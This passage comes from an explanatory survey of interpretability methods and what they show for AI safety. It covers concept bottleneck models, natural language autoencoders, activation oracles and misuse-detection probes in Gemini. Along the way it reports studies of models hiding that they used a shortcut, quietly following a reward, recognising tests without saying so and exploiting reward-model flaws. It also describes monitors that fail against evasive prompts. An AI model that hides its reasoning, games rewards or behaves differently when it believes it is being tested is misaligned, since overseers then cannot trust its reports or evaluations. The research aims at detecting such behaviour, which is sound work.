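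A concept's effect on the model's output can also differ from its effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's swelling score can improve its diagnosis, although changing the swelling itself would not affect the arthritis. The correction shows only how the label head responds to the score. Editing the swelling in the image, as the Causal Concept Effect requires, would also test the encoder, but only a medical experiment could show the effect of treating the swelling.

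### How extra information leaks into a score

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after and the label head uses that information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for images that contain both A and B. Each occurs independently in half of the images, but the model has a score only for A. Joint training could then produce these scores:

| Image | Score for A | Answer ("yes" above 0.75) | Answer after setting A to its true value |
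|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | yes, correct | yes, correct |
| A only | 0.6 | no, correct | yes, wrong |
| No A | 0.1 | no, correct | no, correct |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the score detects A perfectly, but its exact value also reveals B. Replacing the scores with the true values of A removes the information about B and reduces the model's accuracy from 100 to 75 percent.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts, which here is 25 percentage points. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it in bits:

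leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label y, c is the list of concepts as yes-or-no values, and ĉ is the list of exact scores. In the example, leakage is 0.5 bits because half of the images contain A, and for these the exact score resolves a 50/50 choice, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) created a similar situation with three independent concepts. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of them were present, but the model had scores for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875, while the jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two scores could also be used to predict the third concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

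Leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without the task labels. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and a model using their true values could not exceed 50 percent accuracy. They trained the encoder first and then trained a label head on its scores. The label head reached 69 percent accuracy.

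The scores still varied between images because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. This distance also reflects the digit's general shape. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. If a person corrected both scores to 0, the label head would give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy would fall to 50 percent.

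### Detecting and reducing leakage

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in the example with A and B, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such "hard" bottlenecks start with much lower accuracy than its own models and improve more slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. Rounding also does not always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of yes-or-no values for meaningless, random concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image. They also tested a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but could still predict each concept from the other concepts' units, partly because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other.

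Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which can improve accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these richer representations tend to increase leakage.

Accurate concept scores can leak too, as the example with A shows, so checking their accuracy is not enough to rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. One classifier predicts the label from these concepts' true values, and another predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does much better, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts' true values.

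A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information a model's concept scores carried about the label than the true concepts did. With one training run each, leakage was 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's leakage was so low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Correcting concept scores that don't determine the output is no use, even if they are free of leakage.

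### Side channels

Leakage can help a model predict the label because its list of concepts is rarely complete. In the exclusive-or example from Yeh and colleagues, leaving out one concept made all the others useless. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed units r that carry further information from the input to the label head.

However, Koh and colleagues point out that one can no longer cleanly change a single concept, because the side channel may carry it too. Suppose the side channel contains a unit r that equals the concept score c on every training image. A label head that computes 3r is then as accurate on those images as one that computes 3c, but editing c doesn't change its output, just as one of the numbers had no effect in the two-number network from the beginning.

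Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this drawback is avoidable and that useful models often need some leakage. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6 percent of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3 percent. With ordinary training, correcting the concepts hardly improved such a model, so Espinosa Zarlenga also trained it to reduce the label loss measured with all concepts set to their true values. This forces the label head to learn from correct concepts alongside the unnamed units, and correcting concepts then improved accuracy.

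Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the model with the side channel shared 4.31 of the five with the plain CBM, nearly as many as two plain CBMs from different random starts had in common (4.45). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their importance, but it doesn't show how much the other 517 inputs contribute together.

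Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part preserves the information about the label that the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in its own score. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even if a model meets the second condition exactly and the first almost exactly. Their proof uses specially constructed examples, so it doesn't show that such harm is common. Espinosa Zarlenga had conceded that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the label head.

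When a model has a side channel, correcting a concept score can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, and the side channel is an unnamed unit that is 1 if the concept score matches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The label head repeats the score when the unit is 1 and reverses it when the unit is 0, so its answer is always right. If a person corrects a mistaken concept score, the unit stays the same, so the answer becomes wrong.

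### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss covers the case where every concept is correct, but a person may have time to check only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on bird photos. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained models with side channels on each set, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2 percent of the correction orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a training penalty for any single correction that increased the loss reduced this share to 51.4 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

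The 91.2 percent figure counts even a tiny increase at any of 49 intermediate points, so it is a poor measure of the size of the harm. The largest increase per model averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. For comparison, correcting every concept increased the loss by 0.0198 in models trained without either addition.

Verghese and colleagues attribute much of the harm to unfamiliar combinations of concept scores. If a person corrects a bird's wing colour but not the related concepts, the label head may receive a combination unlike any from its training. The unnamed units also stay fixed, so they may no longer fit the corrected scores. The harm tended to be greater when the chosen concepts explained less of the species' identity.

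Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2025 finding that leakage can also make corrections much less effective on images unlike those in the training data, and accepts this as a legitimate concern. This seriously limits human oversight, because a model is more likely to need correcting on such images.

### Building a bottleneck from a network's own features

The concepts that people choose in advance may be poor predictors of the label, or the images may not show them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead took the concepts from an existing image classifier:

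1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations.
2. GPT-4.1 named each feature after seeing images that activated it and images that didn't.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked whether each named concept was present in up to 1,000 images.
4. They trained a new concept layer on these labels and a linear label head on its scores.

The bottleneck uses scores learned from the labels in step 3 instead of the SAE's own scores, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature detects. Training on the labels brings the scores closer to the names, at least as GPT-4.1 interprets them.

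To keep explanations short, they limited the number of concepts needed to account for 95 percent of the contributions to a class score. The limit is an average of five concepts per prediction, though MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes it as using only five for each prediction. The table shows accuracy at this limit.

| Task | Original classifier | Best earlier CBM tested | CBM from SAE features |
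|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

In one case, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the diagnosis. As with any CBM, such an edit explains only the new model. The new model's label head learned from the true classes, not the classifier's predictions, so even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the two models reach their predictions the same way.

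De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. One earlier method marks each concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to it. With random words, this method nearly matched the original bird classifier while using one or two concepts per prediction. If a concept is marked as present only in photos of one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species, whatever the concept is called.

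In their own method, real concepts outperformed random words at three to five concepts per prediction, but not at ten or more. With enough scores, even meaningless ones, a linear label head can recover much of the original activation and predict labels without meaningful concepts. Using few concepts limits this leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since random words still did far better than chance.

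### Do bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders share a geometry?

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that CBMs and SAEs look for the same kind of object. Both learn a list of directions in activation space and give each a score that is never negative. The vectors one can build this way form a cone:

v = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ, with every α at least 0

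For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone contains (3, 1), which is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). It doesn't contain (0, 1), because that would require a negative weight, −1, on the first direction. On this view, human labels determine a CBM's cone, while an SAE learns a cone that reconstructs activations well. Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE, which adds user-specified concepts, combines the two approaches.

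Because SAEs and CBMs share a geometry, one could check an SAE against a CBM. Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are meaningful. Rocchi and colleagues therefore tested whether a few SAE directions could rebuild each CBM direction. Coverage measures how much of the CBM directions the SAE recovers in this way. They also measured how well a linear formula could predict the CBM's scores from the SAE's scores (R², where 1 is perfect), and compared trained SAEs with untrained, random ones.

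| ResNet50 | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Random directions covered far more of the CBM's directions than trained ones did, because they were more widely spread. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, and Rocchi and colleagues recommend using several measures together. R² was higher for the trained SAEs, but even random ones scored 0.85 on birds.

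Although both can be described as cones, an SAE's directions belong to its decoder and add up to an activation, while a CBM's belong to its encoder and produce concept scores. The CBM's label head uses only these scores, so the model never sums its directions. In Haufe's terms, the SAE's directions are patterns and the CBM's are filters, which can point in different directions for the same concept. This may be one reason trained SAEs had low coverage even where they predicted the CBM's scores well. None of these measures involves editing a score, so agreement between two cones doesn't show that edits in them would have the same effect.

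### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of options, and no list of human concepts contains all the information needed for that choice. Its bottleneck therefore usually includes a side channel of unnamed units. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of Llama3-8B with named neurons that a person can adjust to steer its text. Adversarial training keeps information about the named concepts out of the unnamed units. Without this training, steering worked little better than chance.

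The company Guide Labs trained a much larger set of concepts into its 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. The transformer computes an activation for each token as usual, and a concept module then turns it into scores for named and unnamed concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, and the module replaces the original activation with

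new activation = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ

where kᵢ and Kᵢ are the score and vector of a named concept, and uⱼ and Uⱼ those of an unnamed one. The model computes its output from this sum, so, as at the last layer of an image classifier, a concept adds exactly its score times the dot product of its vector and the token's output vector. If a concept has a score of 0.5 and the dot product is 4, it adds 2 to the logit, and setting the score to 0 removes exactly 2.

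The arithmetic is exact, but there are typically many more unnamed concepts than named ones, so "every prediction goes through concepts" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The unnamed concepts act as a side channel and could add 3 to the same logit. A training penalty keeps the two groups uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't make them independent. The released model also has what Guide Labs calls a small correction term beside the concepts.

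*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes over 33,000 named concepts. The concept module takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the company's experiments, larger models also sent more of their predictions through concepts instead of the residual.

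Guide Labs presents concept removal as a way to make the model safer. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) includes among its examples a prompt that led the model to write instructions for making explosives until the company suppressed the concepts behind the answer. The company selected these examples of its own product, so they show that removal can work but not how often. Ismail and colleagues also call removal "unlearning", which overstates the effect because the concept module sits after the transformer. The edit changes which tokens the model selects but not the transformer's weights or the activation it has just computed.

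An outside test by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*, was less favourable. They asked Steerling-8B to identify medical emergencies in short case descriptions. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers edited the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between recognised and missed cases. Setting these scores to zero corrected 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 it had recognised. Setting them to the 95th percentile of their values in recognised cases did slightly better, correcting 19 and causing 24 new misses. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, which was not significantly different from setting the chosen ones to zero.

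These results don't support the idea that concept edits can repair the model's mistakes, but the test was harsh. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues say they come from general web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. The released version is also a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

Chance may also account for many of the changed answers, because the model's original answers involved random sampling. The model recognised 36 percent of the dangerous cases. If all cases were equally hard and an edit only made the model answer again, the edit would correct about 36 percent of the missed cases and introduce errors in 64 percent of the recognised ones. The random edit corrected 31 percent and introduced errors in 62 percent. Repeating the test without random sampling, and choosing the concepts by their names, would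 show more clearly whether editing a named concept has the effect expected from its name.

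## Explanations in words that can be turned back into activations

A bottleneck can also be ordinary text instead of a fixed list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method used for the earlier edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", has two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few sentences, and the reconstructor, which is the write-back decoder, turns that description back into an activation.

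Predictive concept decoders look similar, but their decoder answers questions instead of turning the summary of an activation back into an activation. Editing the summary therefore can't show what the original network would do.

### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to explain, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. They replace the input vector of a special token in the verbalizer's prompt with the activation being explained, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the snippets. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

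Let a be the activation, rescaled to length 1, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

‖a − R(z)‖²

and every step updates both models:

- The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets.
- The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖a − R(z)‖² as its reward, because no gradient passes through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the higher rewards more likely.

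This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, as long as the reconstructor can use it. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So before reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the guesses.

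The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gets a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gets 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

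Rewording the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning, rather than on a private code in the wording that could in principle let the two models reach such scores.

### Editing a description

An edit takes four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes a description z of the activation a.
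2. A person changes some of the words, which gives z′.
3. The reconstructor converts both versions, and the difference is Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
4. The researcher adds this difference to the original activation, now at its normal length: a′ = a + α‖a‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

As with a sparse autoencoder, adding only the difference keeps the part of the activation that the description missed. The number α sets the strength, and at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

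In the rhyme experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" in the description and also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". From α = 0.5 upwards, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the edit produced the intended kind of rhyme only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

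Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The Opus edit may have worked poorly because the plan has more influence at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", the added vector might simply make Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

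The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, averaged the resulting differences from five of them, and added that average only at the formula's last token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, and still always answered with a number.

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment. A vector that only promoted the words in the edited text would make Claude write about penalties. For a penalty on even numbers to lead to an odd answer, the later layers must use the new information when computing the answer. The reconstructor was also trained only to rebuild activations, not to change Claude's answers.

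Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. Claude may respond to the vector as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. Or any hint of punishment may make Claude follow the user more closely, which here would also lead to an odd number. Letting the user ask for any number would distinguish these explanations, because only a penalty on even numbers would then favour odd ones.

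The behaviour itself was fragile. The size of the reward in the formula strongly affected how often Claude gave even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Asking questions about an activation

Huang and colleagues train their predictive concept decoder on a different task. They take three consecutive pieces of web text, each 16 tokens long. Llama-3.1-8B reads the first two, and the encoder reduces its activation at each token of the second piece to 16 active concepts. The answering decoder receives only these concepts and has to predict the third piece token by token:

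loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens of the third piece, concepts)

In the first stage, the encoder and decoder learn together to predict the original web text, not Llama's own output. A concept can therefore help with prediction because it describes the passage, even if Llama doesn't rely on it. The decoder alone then learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

The answers can still reveal things that Llama does not report. In one test, the user asked for a large prime number and gave Llama the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The answering decoder mentioned the shortcut more often, especially after the researchers removed the limit of 16 concepts.

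However, the shortcut was in the user's message, and the encoder had read the activations for that message. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion, in which a model can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text alone. The researchers knew that Llama had used the shortcut because Llama couldn't find the answer without it. The decoder's reply adds little evidence that Llama used the shortcut, since the decoder could have produced the same reply from the message alone.

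An auditor can check the decoder's answers against the list of concepts, but this check has limits. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because the labels came from a separate procedure. But the decoder's answer depends on the active concepts, so we should expect some agreement. Most of the requests also described crimes, which could activate legal concepts regardless of why Llama refused.

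A better test would be to suppress the legal concept in Llama and check whether it still refused. Such evidence exists for another surprising answer Llama sometimes gives, that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of these comparisons, and earlier research had corrected the same mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations directly, without an intermediate list of concepts, and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples, for models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. The oracles' answers are hard to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in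 which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

NLAs also have the advantage of needing no question, since a question can suggest its own answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and its NLA descriptions had referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether Claude thought the user was Russian, it might have said yes because the question suggested it.

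### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they can also recognise one without saying so. To measure this in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check the 50 NLA descriptions for references to a test. They counted the whole transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference.

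Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 percent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They also did so in 16 percent of the tests for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced a suspicion in those tests. In real conversations, the rate was below 1 percent.

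These rates depend heavily on the counting rule. If the grader independently and wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which Claude voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand rarely covered the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure for comparisons, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is in a test.

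Nobody can observe that belief directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

- They compared tests with real use. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those Claude never mentioned being tested.
- They steered Claude with the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this vector raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
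- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results show that the descriptions track some internal difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference could reflect artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. The first and third comparisons can't settle this, because they also change wording and format. Steering is less open to this objection, but it adds information about testing directly to the activation, so a working verbalizer should mention tests afterwards whatever Claude believed before.

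Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create the missing ground truth in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, while keeping any mention of this out of its reasoning. They then used tools built on the original model to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. Just before the reasoning began, the median AUROC across four datasets was 0.66 for the best linear probe, 0.63 for the best activation oracle and 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens resembles the logit lens but approximates the skipped layers by their average derivatives. The researchers chose these versions based on their results on the same datasets, so the scores are probably a little too high.

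They didn't test NLAs, and the sign is an imperfect label. Under the same instructions, it appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU but in 5 percent of answers to the safety benchmark HarmBench. Because the sign appears much more often with exam-like questions than with suspicious requests, a tool could detect awareness of a safety test and still fail to predict the sign.

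It is easier to check whether a method can find a hidden motive if researchers have planted the motive themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified this motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. According to Anthropic, auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. But NLAs trained at a later layer produced no references to reward models, so the descriptions can omit a motive that is present in the model.

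### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

NLA descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and test important findings with other methods.

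The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a given claim is true. On average, deleting a single true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a single false one. But the pattern was too noisy to use for judging individual claims, and false claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, comparing descriptions by how close their reconstructions were to the real activation. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat copies with one claim made false only 60.2 percent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing. The test treated the original descriptions as true, but such descriptions often contain false details,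 so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result towards 50 percent.

Changing one claim makes little difference to the error because it moves the reconstruction only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, and a perpendicular move of that size increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees. Using another conversation's description increased the error by almost 24 degrees.

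Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. Suppose the description of an activation is that it occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction.

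An independent robustness test shows that an NLA's explanations can support reconstruction even when few of their claims are true. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Claude's usual guesses as the warm start and another with deliberately false ones. The first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent, but a judge model rated only 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims and 0.7 percent of the second's as true. Reinforcement learning had reduced the first NLA's share of true claims from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent.

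One possible reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may help the reconstructor a great deal. In another run, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, and reinforcement learning quickly removed it. Training apparently discards text that doesn't help the reconstruction, but a false statement can still help. These NLAs used a small model and little data, and their claims were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

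*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses each claim in a description separately from reconstruction quality. Another option is to reward true claims during training, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. Applying it only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate without making them much vaguer. But the judge could only check claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's own reasoning didn't affect the reward.

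Their NLAs did provide useful information. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was better at guessing a writer's age group, native language or historical period from the descriptions than from the text itself. Reconstruction kept improving with longer training, but after the first 100 of 500 rounds the descriptions became less helpful for dating old prose. They also became less likely to name a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without writing down any steps.

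Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions could help explain Qwen's mistakes. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. If Qwen chose the wrong option, a judge used the NLA description to decide whether the square had misled Qwen or Qwen would have made the same mistake anyway. Neither training beyond the first 100 rounds nor the changes to the NLA's design improved these judgements. Bazzani and Mossing also cite research in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Even if a description rebuilds an activation well, its explanation of the model's behaviour remains a hypothesis until an edit or a changed prompt has the effect that the explanation predicts.

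## Which safety claims each kind of basis can support

Some safety measures don't require an explanation of a model's behaviour. A developer who wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks only has to recognise them. Showing that a model has no hidden goal takes much stronger evidence. The table sorts safety claims into four types by the evidence they need.

| Type | Example | What can support it | Test | How it fails |
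|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | "This probe flags 97% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests" | A descriptive basis | Error rates at a fixed threshold on new data | The data or the model changes |
| Dependence | "The model refuses because it represents the request as harmful" | Any direction or feature that one can remove or replace | Remove or replace the concept at realistic values and compare with random edits | The removal is incomplete, a backup takes over, or other concepts suffer |
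| Control | "This edit halves deceptive answers and costs 1% of accuracy" | A causally usable basis | Effect and side effects on new inputs | The effect varies with context, or nobody measured the right side effect |
| Absence | "The model has no goal of deceiving its users" | No basis alone | Plant the concept in similar models and count how often the method finds it | The concept lies outside the basis or stays inactive during the test |

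These claims don't imply one another. In the two-number network from the beginning, a probe on a₂ supports a claim of perfect detection, and the dictionary with the single direction (1, 1) supports a claim of control. Neither shows which number the output depends on. A model may also depend on a concept that no fixed direction can control, because the best direction changes with context.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. By that standard, a detector can be valuable if someone acts on its alerts, even if it explains nothing.

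### Detecting misuse in real traffic

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they developed these probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes take very little extra compute because the model computes these activations anyway.

The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained nearly all their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, where a harmful request sat next to whole code repositories. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short attack has little effect on the score of a long prompt. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 100 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is 2. With 899,900 harmless tokens instead of 100, the average is −0.999.

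The probe they selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This avoids diluting the signal from a short attack, but taking the maximum increases the risk of false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless window in a million happens to look like an attack, and the windows are independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows has a 59 percent chance of a false alarm. The table shows both missed attacks and false alarms.

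| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Selected probe, best window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| A probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

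The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and none of the classifiers was secure against prompts written to evade detection.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent can be too high, because attacks are rare. If one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million such prompts the selected probe would catch 97 of the 100 attacks and raise about 12,300 false alarms, or 127 for each attack caught. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8 percent of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

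### Deception probes in new settings

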